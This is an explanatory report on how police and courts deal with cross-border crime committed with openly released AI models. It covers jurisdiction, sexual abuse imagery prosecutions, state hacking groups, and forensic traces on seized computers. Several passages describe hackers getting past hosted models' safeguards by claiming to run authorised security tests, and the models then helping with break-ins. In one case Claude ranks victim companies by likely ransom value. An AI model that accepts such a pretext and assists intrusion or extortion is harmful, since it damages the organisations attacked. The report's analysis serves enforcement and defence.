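# Enforcing the law against cross-border misuse of openly released AI models

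## What is an openly released model, and who is involved when one is misused?

An openly released AI model is one that anyone may download and run on a computer of their choice without asking the company that made it. Hospitals, banks and universities run such models to keep sensitive data in-house. Criminals use them for crimes including fraud, hacking and producing sexual abuse imagery. When offender and victim live in different countries, the police face all the usual difficulties of cross-border computer crime. They also face a further difficulty because the offender runs the model himself, so no company has a record of what he asked it to do. How much this matters depends on how far the authorities could act against him anyway.

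### Weights, open and hosted

A trained model consists mostly of numbers called weights. During training, the developer runs the model on a huge number of examples and adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. The weights then largely determine how the model responds to a user's input. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify, such as Meta's Llama 4 or the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1. People often call these models "open source", but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that most developers who publish weights don't release the training code and data. The difference hardly matters for a criminal investigation, since the weights alone are enough to run the model. A hosted model stays on a company's servers, and users send it requests through a website or a programming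 interface without ever receiving the weights. The report estimates that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best hosted ones.

Small models run on laptops, but the largest need far more computing power, which many users rent. An offender who rents it relies on a provider that investigators can locate. The US telecommunications agency, NTIA, says in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that large or heavily used models are more likely to depend on commercial data centres, and that this affects how well legal tools such as takedown requests can control their spread.

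### What a developer gives up on release

The company behind a hosted model can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and enforce its terms of use. It can also change its filters quickly, close an account or shut the service down. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts the critical boundary at the public release of the weights, because the developer can then do none of this to copies that other people hold. The developer also has no logs of how those copies are used. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) concede in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Chinese developer Z.AI helped to write, that developers cannot observe deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace misuse to its source.

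The developer also loses the ability to recall the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. When outsiders found that an April update of the hosted model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. A model hub, a website from which people download weights, can delete its copy. That stops many casual users, but anyone who saved the file can pass it on. Developers can also release a model without a hub. The French company Mistral released Mixtral 8x7b over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator to whom a court could send an order.

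Users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards, which are the training and filters meant to make it refuse harmful requests. Some developers attach licences that forbid harmful uses, but NTIA considered these hard to enforce, and they are unlikely to deter someone planning extortion.

Hosts miss some misuse too. Users trick hosted models into giving harmful answers, and Tse and colleagues note that hosts have a limited view of what customers finally do with the output. But a host does have the user's account, usually some payment or login details, and often a record of requests, all of which investigators can ask for.

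### An invented case

Suppose a man lives in a safe haven, a state that will neither extradite nor seriously prosecute people who attack victims abroad. He downloads an open-weight model and loads it onto servers he rents in a second country. He uses the model to write the deceptive emails and code he needs to break into a hospital in a third country, then locks the patient records and demands payment in cryptocurrency. The company that trained the model is in a fourth country and has never heard of him.

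If the man had used a hosted model, the company in the fourth country might have noticed him, cut him off partway through or handed over his account details afterwards. It can do none of this with a downloaded copy. But the server company still has its rental records, the hospital has its network logs, and the man has to collect his money somehow, so the release removed only one of several sources of evidence. If he had run a smaller model on a machine in his flat, there would be no rental records either.

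### The parties

Up to seven parties may have a part in an offence like this one.

| Party | Part in the offence | How visible |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the model and publishes the weights | Usually a known company or institute |
| Model hub | Stores the file and offers it for download | Usually a known company |
| Modifier | Alters the model, sometimes to strip its safeguards, and may republish it | Often only a username |
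| Seller of a criminal service | Packages tools for paying offenders | Hidden, though he has to advertise |
| Cloud provider | Rents out the computers | Usually a known company, sometimes an obscure offshore one |
| User | Commits the offence | Hidden |
| Victim | Bears the loss | Known, if the victim notices and reports |

Courts can easily find the large companies involved. Hugging Face, the main hub, holds more than 3 million models and serves more than 18 million people, according to Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, where the chipmaker's chief executive announced an agreement to buy it for about $12.9 billion. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that a US ban would reach the large cloud companies Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that the real enforcement problem is offshore facilities and foreign customers.

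It is harder to identify modifiers and judge their intent. Many publish under usernames, and Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, observes that stripping a model's safeguards does not by itself show that the modifier built it for attacks. Hugging Face forbids models designed to produce malicious code or gain unauthorised access, and in October 2026 it took down one that its maker had openly marketed for offensive hacking. Many altered models are published without any such stated purpose. Tse and colleagues sort potential misusers into four levels, from ordinary users who modify nothing to groups with a developer's resources, and argue that what passes between levels matters most. Modifiers are important because one competent team can strip a model's safeguards and republish it for everyone at lower levels to download.

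Attackers can also buy ready-made tools. Phishing kits and rentable ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays) had already lowered the skill an attacker needs, according to De Gregorio's *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). Underground markets now also sell pre-packaged AI tools, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Sellers need customers, so they are more exposed than someone who runs a model alone and tells nobody.

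Apart from the victim, the parties that are easiest to find tend to be the least directly involved in the crime. It is tempting to hold these firms responsible in place of the offender because they can be found, but their distance from the crime makes it hard to say what they are responsible for. Casper and colleagues warn that open-weight models often pass through many rounds of modification and redistribution across several countries, which blurs who is accountable for a harm. The original developer may be two or three versions removed from the copy used to cause it.

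### Which state may claim the crime

A state needs a legal ground before its courts can try someone, and criminal law offers several. The oldest is territory, which applies when the offence happened within the state's borders. Most states extend this to effects, so an attack on a computer inside their borders counts even if the attacker was elsewhere. Another ground is the offender's nationality. The Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime treaty, requires its members to provide for both grounds, as Lexpera's *The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime* summarises. Broadly, the nationality ground applies only if the act was also a crime where the person did it.

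The victim's nationality is a more disputed ground for jurisdiction. The cybercrime convention that the UN General Assembly adopted in December 2024 permits it, but Scher-Zagier (2025) strongly objects in *Jurisdictional Creep*. He imagines an American journalist who reports, from the United States, on a badly secured company database that exposes Russian citizens' data. Russia could claim the case because the victims are Russian, and ask Turkey to arrest her when she changes planes in Istanbul. He also thinks this ground is unnecessary for cybercrime because the other grounds already cover it.

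The hospital case supports his last point. The hospital's state can claim jurisdiction over the crime because the damage happened there, and the state with the servers can claim it because part of the attack ran there. The haven state has the strongest claim, since the man is there and is probably its citizen, but it does not intend to use it. Only the developer's state lacks an obvious ground, because training and publishing the model were not part of the extortion.

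There are therefore many claims to jurisdiction, but a state with a claim may lack the power to act on it. A negotiating draft of the United Nations convention provided that nothing in it entitles a state to carry out functions in another state's territory that the other state's law reserves for its own authorities. The hospital's state may charge the man and even issue a warrant, but its police may not go abroad to arrest him.

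### What enforcement has to complete

From the hospital's point of view, full enforcement takes six steps.

1. **Notice the crime.** Extortion announces itself, because the offender wants payment. Someone who quietly copies the records may go undetected for months.
2. **Attribute it.** Attribution means establishing which person, group or state committed the offence. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* to the Budapest Convention calls it "necessary and crucial" to trace communications back from victim to perpetrator, and warns that past traffic records may no longer exist or may lead nowhere because the intruder has changed his route.
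3. **Obtain usable evidence.** The rental records are in the second country. The hospital's state normally has to ask for them through mutual legal assistance, the formal procedure by which one state collects evidence for another's criminal case, and the result has to satisfy a court.
4. **Gain custody.** Either the police arrest the man on their own soil or another state hands him over, which is extradition.
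5. **Convict him.** Prosecutors must prove that this man did it, which takes more than showing that his server did.
6. **Recover the losses.** Someone has to find the money and return it.

The steps don't always happen in the listed order, and police sometimes seize the money without ever catching the offender. A conviction, though, requires all of the first five steps, so their success rates multiply. Suppose, using invented figures, that each of the five succeeds in 70% of the cases that reach it. Then 0.7⁵, or about 17%, of crimes end in a conviction. If custody succeeds in only 2% of cases because most offenders live in havens, the figure falls to about 0.5%, and perfect success at the other four steps could raise it only to 2%. Open weights mainly make attribution and gathering evidence harder. Where custody is already the bottleneck, this prevents few convictions, because few cases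 would have ended in one anyway.

Before the current generation of open-weight models, an expert group on electronic evidence had already concluded that most cybercrime victims "cannot expect that justice will be served". The group blamed cloud computing, territoriality and jurisdiction. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2022) to a later protocol repeats the group's words.

Attribution can also mean working out which model the offender used. De Gregorio expects this to be difficult because the user can disable identifying marks and the developer has no record of the activity. A prosecutor in the hospital case mostly doesn't need to know the model, since extortion is a crime whatever software drafted the email. The model's identity matters much more to someone who wants to sue the developer or measure how much harm a given release has caused.

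### Punishing, deterring and preventing

Even if all six steps succeeded, the hospital would already have lost its records for a week. Punishing an offender, deterring others and preventing the harm are separate aims, and a measure can achieve one without helping the others.

If police seize the rented servers before the man locks the files, they prevent the attack but don't punish him, and he can rent more servers the next day. If he carries out the attack and later takes a holiday in a country that extradites him, a court may punish him. Whether the sentence deters others depends on how likely they think they are to be caught, and an extortionist who never leaves the haven may reasonably conclude that he is safe there. If the hospital's state announces an indictment with no prospect of arrest, it punishes him only slightly, by limiting where he can travel, though it might scare off his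 business partners. A hospital that keeps good offline backups can prevent most of the damage from locked files without any help from the law.

A company that hosts a model can prevent a fair amount of misuse itself by refusing requests and closing accounts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that prevention alone can't be relied on once the weights are public, so it also calls for tools to trace harmful models and their actions in the wild. Tracing helps only if someone can act on the results, and in the hospital case the haven state's authorities are best placed to do so.

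## Which crimes have been committed with downloaded models?

The best-documented crimes committed with downloaded models involve sexual abuse images, and in the two clearest cases police could examine the offender's own computer. The evidence for hacking is thinner. Attackers certainly use open-weight models, but often on somebody else's servers, so hackers reported to have used DeepSeek, for example, may not have downloaded it.

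### Sexual abuse imagery

US prosecutors allege that Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, installed Stable Diffusion, an image generator with downloadable weights, on his personal laptop. According to the appeal ruling in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), they say he added components that enabled it to depict genitals, then wrote prompts to generate images of young children and exclude adults. The Independent reported that police found more than 13,000 AI-generated images on his devices, many showing child sexual abuse. The prosecutors concede that the images in the charges show no real child, but Anderegg allegedly sent several images to a 15-year-old boy over Instagram.

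Because of those messages, Instagram reported the account to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports, and police traced it to him. Instagram would have had nothing to report if he had kept the images to himself. He had also told the boy how he made the pictures with Stable Diffusion, so investigators knew which model to look for before they opened the laptop. A grand jury charged him in May 2024 with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors and with sending them to a child under 16. The four counts together carry up to 70 years in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Man Arrested for Producing, Distributing, and Possessing AI-Generated Images of Minors*.

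The possession charge failed on constitutional grounds. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the US Supreme Court held that a state can't punish someone merely for keeping obscene material at home. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), it made an exception for sexual images of real children, because making them involves abusing a child. But in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), it struck down a ban on computer-made sexual images of children, since nobody abuses a child to make those. Congress responded in 2003 with a narrower law, which covers only obscene images but applies even if the child doesn't exist.

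Anderegg's images fall between these precedents. Prosecutors call them obscene, they show no real child, and he kept them at home. The government argued that such images help abusers groom children, make abuse seem normal, feed the market for real images and make it harder to prove that a given image is real. On 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, answered that the Supreme Court had rejected all these arguments in 2002 and that lower courts must follow that decision. The judges expressed misgivings, and two of the three said they would welcome new guidance from the Supreme Court.

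The ruling covers only possession at home. The other three charges stand because the appeal didn't concern them. Federal law requires a link to interstate commerce, which the prosecutors planned to show partly by proving that the defendant had downloaded Stable Diffusion from the internet.

A man was convicted in Denmark in a case involving 36,209 images that he had made with programs on his own computer. According to the judgments, published by the Danish prosecution service (Anklagemyndigheden) as *AM2025.06.12V* (2025), he shared the images through a website and a chat channel and sold them by subscription between March and November 2023, earning at least €3,329. He wrote in one chat message that he would be in jail in 12 months anyway. His messages also mention Stable Diffusion, but the judgments never formally establish which model made which image.

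He admitted the facts but argued that pictures of nonexistent children were legal. The court disagreed, because Danish law covers any image that looks like a photograph, whether or not the child exists. In January 2025 the trial court gave him 15 months and suspended 12 of them, mainly because nobody had shown that the models he used were trained on real abuse images. In June the Western High Court raised the sentence to 18 months and suspended none of it. One of the six people voting would have kept most of it suspended.

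A police witness at the appeal said he had tried and failed to produce pornographic images with a model that hadn't been trained on any, and that only models trained on such material could do it. Together with the components that Anderegg allegedly added, this suggests that people who retrain and republish image models play a large part in this kind of crime. Their retraining may also involve images of real children. The Danish defendant wrote that some people in his chat group were using models trained on real abuse images, and the police witness couldn't rule out that real children's pictures had been used to make some of the images in the case.

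OpenVoiceNews' *Authorities Sound Alarm Over Surge in AI-Driven Abuse Content* (2025) links this man to Operation Cumberland, a Danish-led police operation supported by Europol, the EU's police agency. He is probably the operation's main suspect, since the subscription scheme matches. The dates fit less well, because Europol says the main suspect was arrested in November 2024, while the charges concern what this man possessed a year earlier.

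Danish police identified 273 subscribers in 19 countries and passed on their names, according to the Australian Federal Police's *Operation Cumberland* (2025). By the end of February 2025, police had arrested 25 people, searched 33 homes and seized 173 devices, according to Janofsky's *Global crackdown on AI-generated child sexual abuse material leads to 25 arrests*. The participating countries were mostly European, along with Australia, Canada and New Zealand. One suspect, arrested in Banja Luka, Bosnia and Herzegovina, had paid for his subscription through PayPal, according to the Council of Europe's *Denmark, Bosnia and Herzegovina and others*.

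Police in Cumberland traced AI-made images across many borders by following a list of customers. The two Australians were charged with possessing or accessing abuse material, and those charges didn't depend on whether they had run a model themselves. The seller is the only person in the operation known to have made images on his own machine. Every country on the list was willing to help, so the case doesn't show what happens when a customer lives in a country that isn't.

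Even willing countries had gaps in their laws. Europol said the lack of national legislation made the work "exceptionally challenging", as the BBC's *Dozens arrested in global hit against AI-generated child abuse* reported. Laws also differ between countries, as the American and Danish rulings show. Keeping obscene, realistic but fictional images at home is a crime in Denmark and Australia, but the US Constitution protects it in the Seventh Circuit. This difference matters across borders because of dual criminality, the rule that a state helps or extradites only if the act is a crime in both countries.

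Other convictions provide less evidence of crimes committed with downloaded models than the headlines suggest. Hugh Nelson, whom a British court jailed for 18 years in 2024, used Daz 3D, a commercial program, to turn photographs of real children into abuse images, according to PetaPixel's *Man Jailed for 18 Years for Making AI-Generated Child Abuse Images* (2024). Risto Bergman, sentenced in Scotland in May 2025, used what Gold Radio's *Risto Bergman* (2025) calls a legitimate AI app. In the United States, Anthaney O'Connor was sentenced to 70 months after pleading guilty in July 2025 to receiving abuse images from another offender, and he also had AI-generated ones, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Alaska Man Who Received Images of Child Pornography and Possessed AI-Generated Images*. Prosecutors don't have to prove which model made an image to convict someone of receiving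 or possessing it, so downloaded models may have been used in some cases like his without being identified.

### Espionage

Hackers who work for a government are a separate case, because the state best placed to arrest them is the one they work for. The public evidence about these groups and open-weight models consists mainly of two findings.

The first is LAMEHUG, malware that Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, described in *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector* (2025). In July 2025, Ukrainian government bodies received emails that appeared to come from a ministry official, with the malware in an attachment. LAMEHUG carries plain-language descriptions of tasks, such as gathering details of the computer or copying Office documents, instead of the ready-made commands that most malware carries. It sends these descriptions to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight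 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, then runs the Windows commands the model returns and uploads the results to the attackers.

MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a standard catalogue of hacking techniques, lists the LAMEHUG malware as the first known to query a language model during an attack. The attackers used a model on Hugging Face's servers rather than a downloaded copy, so Hugging Face could in principle log the malware's requests and block them. The malware also had to specify which model to use, so analysts could identify the model from the malware.

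It's unclear how much the model helped. Google found the same malware, which it calls PROMPTSTEAL, in live operations, but iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* points out that Google's report doesn't confirm that the generated commands worked reliably. Attackers also routinely write commands of this kind in advance. CERT-UA linked the campaign with moderate confidence to APT28. *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), published by SSSCIP, the Ukrainian agency that runs CERT-UA, says Russia's special services control the group. Neither source names an individual whom a court could charge.

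The second finding comes from TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company. In August 2026 it said that state-affiliated Chinese groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began handing routine work and malware development to AI. The company had obtained scripts and logs that showed DeepSeek in use at several stages of attacks, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. It gave three examples:

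- Grimfengxi used DeepSeek to write code that exploits software flaws.
- Huapi attacked a Taiwanese company's email system with a Chinese model that was probably DeepSeek.
- Teleboyi used DeepSeek to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains.

TeamT5 couldn't always identify the model, and it isn't clear from the published account whether the groups ran DeepSeek's weights themselves or sent requests to the company's own service. The researchers say hackers like DeepSeek because it is cheap to run and easy to customise, and avoid the stronger Kimi K3 because it costs too much to run. That suggests at least some of them run their own copies, though hosted services also charge more for larger models. The doubling is based on a before-and-after comparison, so something other than AI may explain part of it.

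Chinese hackers also used American hosted models. A group called Slime22 posed as an engineer doing a security test to get Anthropic's Claude Code to help it move through a Taiwanese technology company's systems. A small company that sells hacking tools to at least four groups used ChatGPT to help break into a stolen Signal message database. In some cases nobody knows which kind of model the attackers used. For instance, after AI agents broke into Taiwanese government systems in July 2026, the security company that analysed the attack couldn't identify the model.

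### Ordinary hacking and extortion

Outside espionage, the most detailed account of a hacker using an open-weight model also involves a hosted copy. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied a man in Zhuhai, China, who had set up DeepSeek to find and attack vulnerable systems with little supervision. The researchers know a great deal about him because his AI agent accidentally put his home directory on the internet. Configuration files in it show that he sent his requests to DeepSeek's own servers, even though anyone can download its models.

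His automated attacks all failed because one set of targets lacked a setting that the exploit needed and the other required a login. He also ran attacks by hand, which let him take data from three organisations and run commands on 11 systems belonging to others. He had tried American models too. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked some requests and that it had disabled an account it believes was his. Unit 42 names his online aliases and his city, but reports no arrest.

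There is even less evidence of downloaded models being used for ransomware. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, writes in *LLMs & Ransomware* that AI has made ransomware crews faster without giving them new kinds of attack. Its main example of a real extortion campaign used Claude Code, a hosted product. It expects the most capable crews to move to models they run themselves, but the examples of AI-driven ransomware it cites, such as a program called PromptLock, are still early, clumsy prototypes.

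### The criminal market

Many sellers of criminal AI tools rent models from mainstream providers instead of building on free weights, even though no company can take free weights away. *The AI era of cybercrime has arrived* (2026), from the security vendor ThreatDown, traced the infrastructure behind some of the most active tools and found that they work this way. The tools have pricing pages and checkouts, like other commercial software.

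Muncaster (2026) reports in *Infosecurity Europe* that the security company Halcyon reached a similar result after reviewing 4,000 entries from 77 Telegram channels, 20 dark-web forums and five underground markets. Most of the offers were for hosted services that sellers had stolen access to or whose safeguards they had bypassed, and a stolen ChatGPT account cost as little as ten cents. Storm-2139, a group that Microsoft took to court, also sold access to hosted models. At these prices, criminals have little reason to buy hardware to run a large model themselves unless they expect the account to be closed or its logs to reach the police.

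ThreatDown also found more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face with labels such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", which advertise that the models no longer refuse harmful requests. Users downloaded these models over 22 million times in 30 days. Models without safeguards are therefore easy to get and popular, but these figures are weak evidence of crime, because the labels are the publishers' own claims, one person can download many files, and people also want such models for fiction, for security testing or to avoid pointless refusals.

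A survey by SentinelOne and Censys, a company that scans the internet, came closer to observing use. The researchers spent 293 days looking for publicly reachable computers running models through Ollama, a popular tool for running open-weight models on one's own machine. About 30% of the computers were in China and 20% in the United States, according to MEXC's *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* (2026), a repost of a news report. The researchers could read the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model, in roughly a quarter of the models. They judged that 7.5% of these prompts could enable harmful activity, including hacking, fraud and in some cases sexual abuse material. They also found hundreds of cases in which someone had explicitly removed the safeguards.

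Only a quarter of the prompts were visible, so the ones judged harmful amount to about 2% of all the models in the survey (0.25 × 0.075 ≈ 0.019). Even these prompts aren't crimes. They show how an operator set up a model, but not what anyone did with it or to whom. The sample also leaves out anyone who kept their machine off the public internet, which presumably includes most competent criminals. The researchers warn that outsiders can take over exposed machines and use them to produce spam or phishing emails, so the owner of such a machine may be a victim.

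### How much of this involves downloaded weights

In the cases above, prosecutors and researchers connected seven offenders or groups to an open-weight model: Anderegg, the Danish seller, the LAMEHUG attackers, TeamT5's three groups and the man in Zhuhai. Only the first two clearly ran the model on their own computers, and both made sexual abuse images. The LAMEHUG attackers and the man in Zhuhai used hosted copies, and it is unknown whether TeamT5's groups did. So between two and five of the seven used downloaded weights, and none of the hackers is known to have done so. Including the hackers and extortionists who used Claude or ChatGPT would lower the share.

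These are only the published cases, and publication is heavily skewed towards hosted models. SentinelLABS says that most of what researchers know about attackers' use of AI comes from the companies that host the models, and only occasionally from victims who find traces of it. Anthropic can publish a report on a hacker who used Claude, but nobody has the records to do the same for a downloaded copy. Even hosted use can go unreported, because the companies behind Chinese models don't publish accounts of criminal misuse, according to *Dark models* (Lee, 2026). A count of known cases therefore understates criminal use of downloaded models, probably by a lot, but there is no good way to estimate by how much.

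The known cases also tend to involve offenders who dealt with other people. Anderegg allegedly sent his images to a boy on Instagram, and the Danish seller ran a subscription business. The type of crime also affects whether police discover that a model was used. An abuse image is itself illegal and stays on the disk, so police who seize a computer have a reason to ask how its owner made it. A fraudulent email looks much the same whether a person, ChatGPT or a downloaded model wrote it, so a fraud investigation is unlikely to uncover the model. Fraud may well be the most common crime committed with downloaded models, but none of the fraud cases above can be traced to one.

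Security companies have the opposite incentive, because they sell protection against the threats they describe. In its announcement, ThreatDown tells readers they have six months to prepare and invites them to request a demonstration of its products. Halcyon's most striking figure is a rise of more than 3,800% in posts about AI tools between December and February, from a base of 38 posts. These companies also have some of the best data, and not all of them exaggerate. SentinelLABS, for example, warns against inferring a revolution from a handful of cases. The companies' direct observations, such as logs and malware code, deserve more trust than their trend lines and forecasts. But discounting their exaggeration doesn't correct the undercount of local use, because a vendor can overstate the danger of the known cases and know nothing about the rest.

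## Can investigators identify the user and prove what was done?

Police can still trace an offender who runs a model on his own computer, because most of the evidence that leads them to a person has nothing to do with the model. But they lose the records that a company hosting the model would have kept, which might have given them an early lead. The offender's computer may hold an equally full record of what he asked the model to do, but investigators have to find the computer first.

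### What a model company can hand over

The company behind a hosted model can usually tell investigators which account sent a request, how the customer paid, and when and from which IP addresses they logged in. It often has the prompts and the model's answers too. Account and login details help identify the user, and the prompts show what that person did and often what they wanted.

Proof of the user's intent matters more now that criminals hand work to AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out long tasks with little supervision. Krook (2026) argues in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that a user's prompts are very important in these cases because they set the agent's goals and limits. In law, an agent has no guilty mind, so a prosecutor has to prove the user's intent, and the prompts may be the best evidence of it.

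| Evidence | Hosted model | Model run locally |
|---|---|---|
| Who the user is | Account, payment and login details at the company | Nothing at the developer |
| Prompts and answers | Often at the company, sometimes on the user's machine as well | Only on the user's machine, if the program saves them |
| Times of use | Company logs | Files and logs on the machine |
| Misuse in progress | The company may notice it | Only the victim is likely to notice |
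| When investigators can get the evidence | Before they have a suspect, if the company cooperates | After they find the machine, or if its contents leak |

With openly released models, the most serious loss to investigators is probably early warning from the developer. According to CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first 'near-autonomous' AI attack on government target in Taiwan*, Anthropic said in autumn 2025 that it had stopped a largely automated espionage campaign. No developer could have done that if the attackers had been running a downloaded copy of its model.

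A company's records can also be misleading or out of reach. The details on a stolen account, for instance, belong to somebody else. If the company is abroad, investigators need a legal way to obtain its records. Taiwanese police investigating a Chinese hacker might get no more evidence from a Chinese model company's servers than from a copy of the model he had downloaded.

### The hacker in Addis Ababa

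A case from June 2026 shows that a model company's records may contribute little to an investigation, even when the offender uses hosted models. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes how a friend of the researchers discovered an intruder using the friend's server to attack other companies. Before cleaning the server, the friend copied the intruder's working directory and gave it to the researchers.

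The intruder had installed two AI agents on the server, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and used Codex occasionally. The models ran on Anthropic's and OpenAI's computers, but the agent programs ran on the hacked server and saved their logs there. The researchers recovered more than 1,000 sessions, including the intruder's prompts, the tools the agents used and the models' internal reasoning. The files documented break-ins at at least 14 companies.

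The logs are also good evidence of intent. The intruder told the models that he was doing authorised security tests, and they objected only ten times. But he asked Claude to estimate how much ransom the stolen data might bring, and Claude ranked the companies by value in a report titled "Goldmine". Nothing in the logs confirms that he made any money, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026).

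He revealed his identity when he asked Claude to help edit his CV, which contained his full name, location, education and LinkedIn profile. He later confirmed his home internet address to the agent while checking whether someone had hacked one of his machines. The researchers believe, from this and other evidence, that he is a young man living in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia. Help Net Security mentions no arrest.

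Anthropic's account records might at first have pointed to the wrong person, because the intruder had stolen his copy of Claude Code from a software developer who used it to design websites. The logs show that someone broke into the developer's server on 2 February 2026. Two weeks later the whole installation was on another server, which the intruder controlled, and for a time the logs contain both men's work. An investigator who asked Anthropic for the account holder's name would presumably have got the developer's. The login addresses might then have led to the second server, and from there to whoever was paying for it.

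Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the same man could now automate his attacks just as well with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model he could run himself. If he had done so, Anthropic and OpenAI would have had nothing to hand over. But the researchers got his name from files on a server whose owner had noticed a break-in, not from either company, and an agent program can save files like these whichever model it uses.

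He was unusually careless, though, and researchers mostly learn about people like him. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro you've got this* draws on a large collection of prompt logs left on machines that ran tools such as Claude Code and Gemini. Hackers had accidentally exposed the logs online, and most came from closed models, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Such logs are good evidence of what attackers do with AI, but they can't show what share of attackers police could identify, because they leave out everyone who avoided this mistake.

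### The attack on Taiwan's government

The July 2026 attack on Taiwanese government systems left a similar set of files, but nobody has publicly named a suspect. Dream, an Israeli security company, found a 160-megabyte archive online while tracking hackers. The archive held 1,395 files, according to Tom's Hardware's *Suspected China-linked hackers used AI*. Dream called it the agents' "complete operational workspace" and used it to reconstruct the attack.

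The attack ran for four days in early July, with up to eight agents working at once. The agents mapped 21 government systems, broke into at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. They then turned to the nuclear safety agency, government suppliers and at least seven energy companies. When one method failed, they looked for others in vulnerability databases and published research.

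People still chose the operation's targets, set its goals and assembled its software, as a security executive pointed out in SC Media's *Taiwan confirms AI assisted cyberattack on government systems*. Taiwan's digital ministry also described a mix of manual work and AI agents. It said the attack came from overseas and that the authorities had issued warnings from 20 July, according to Ynetnews' *Taiwan confirms AI-driven attack after Israeli firm investigation* (2026).

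Dream couldn't determine which model the agents used, as Lee notes. CyberScoop reports that the hackers used open-source AI models, but the open-source parts that Dream identified were Hermes and OpenClaw, two agent frameworks. A framework gives a model tools and passes it tasks, and the model can be hosted or downloaded. The attackers got past the model's safeguards by calling the attack an authorised test, which suggests it still had some, but so do most open-weight models as released. The case therefore can't be counted as a crime committed with downloaded weights.

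The evidence about the attackers is mostly linguistic. Documents in the archive were in Simplified Chinese, the written standard in mainland China, while the stolen data was in the Traditional Chinese used in Taiwan. According to Liu's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan*, experts suspect a link to China, but neither Taiwan nor Dream would confirm where the attack came from. TechRadar's *World first autonomous end to end AI attack against Taiwan* reports that Dream didn't tie it to any known group either. A court could not convict anyone just because the instructions were in Simplified Chinese.

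If the attackers used a hosted model, investigators could have used its name to work out which company to ask for account and login records. The name of a downloaded model would have revealed almost nothing about the attackers, because anyone can download the same file. The most important thing for investigators to learn about the model is therefore whether a company was hosting it.

A prosecutor would also have to show that the archive was genuine. Dream declined to share the data with Reuters, so outsiders can't easily check its reconstruction. The Addis Ababa files raise a similar problem, because the owner of a hacked server copied them before the police saw the machine. A defence lawyer would ask who had handled the files and whether anyone could have changed them.

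### What a seized computer can show

When police have the offender's computer, the records on it can be as detailed as those kept by a company that hosts a model. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (Murtuza, 2026) tested what three popular programs for running models leave behind. LM Studio is a desktop application with a chat window. Ollama runs models in the background and takes requests from a command line or from other programs. llama.cpp is the underlying software that both use to run models.

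Murtuza installed each program on clean virtual machines running Windows 11 and Ubuntu Linux, which made six setups. He copied the disk before and after installing the program and downloading models, so that he could attribute any new file to the program. He ran the same script of ten prompts on each setup, including a question about baking a cake, a request for computer code and unique keywords to search for later. He captured the machine's working memory during the chats, shut it down normally and searched the disk.

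- **LM Studio** left the most. All ten prompts and all the answers were on the disk, along with the times, the settings and the name of the model.
- **Ollama** had saved every prompt typed at its command line, but its history file contained no answers. Requests from other programs weren't in that file either, though Ollama's server log may record that they happened.
- **llama.cpp** keeps no chat history of its own. Murtuza recovered prompts where the operating system had saved the commands that contained them. In one way of using the program, the disk held no prompts at all, and an examiner would have to look for them in the memory of a machine that was still running.

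The last result means that police who find the computer switched on during a search may need to copy its memory before they unplug it.

An examiner can usually identify the model as well. Ollama keeps a list of hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents, and a matching hash shows that a particular version was on the machine. The model file normally records the model's design and size. LM Studio stores models in folders named after their publisher on Hugging Face, so a seized computer could lead police to the person who modified the model.

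Other files can connect the user to a victim. LM Studio saves text from documents that a user loads into a chat, and this text sometimes remains after he deletes the originals. If the extortionist in the invented hospital case had used it to sort through stolen patient records, parts of them might still be on his disk.

Murtuza's recovery rates come from ten prompts per setup on fresh machines, so examiners can use them to decide where to look but not to predict how often they will succeed. He assumed the user hadn't made sophisticated attempts to hide anything. He also left out cloud computers and servers with several users, although offenders who run the largest models may well rent such machines. American judges who apply the *Daubert* standard for expert evidence ask, among other things, whether a method has a known error rate, and a study this small can't supply a reliable one.

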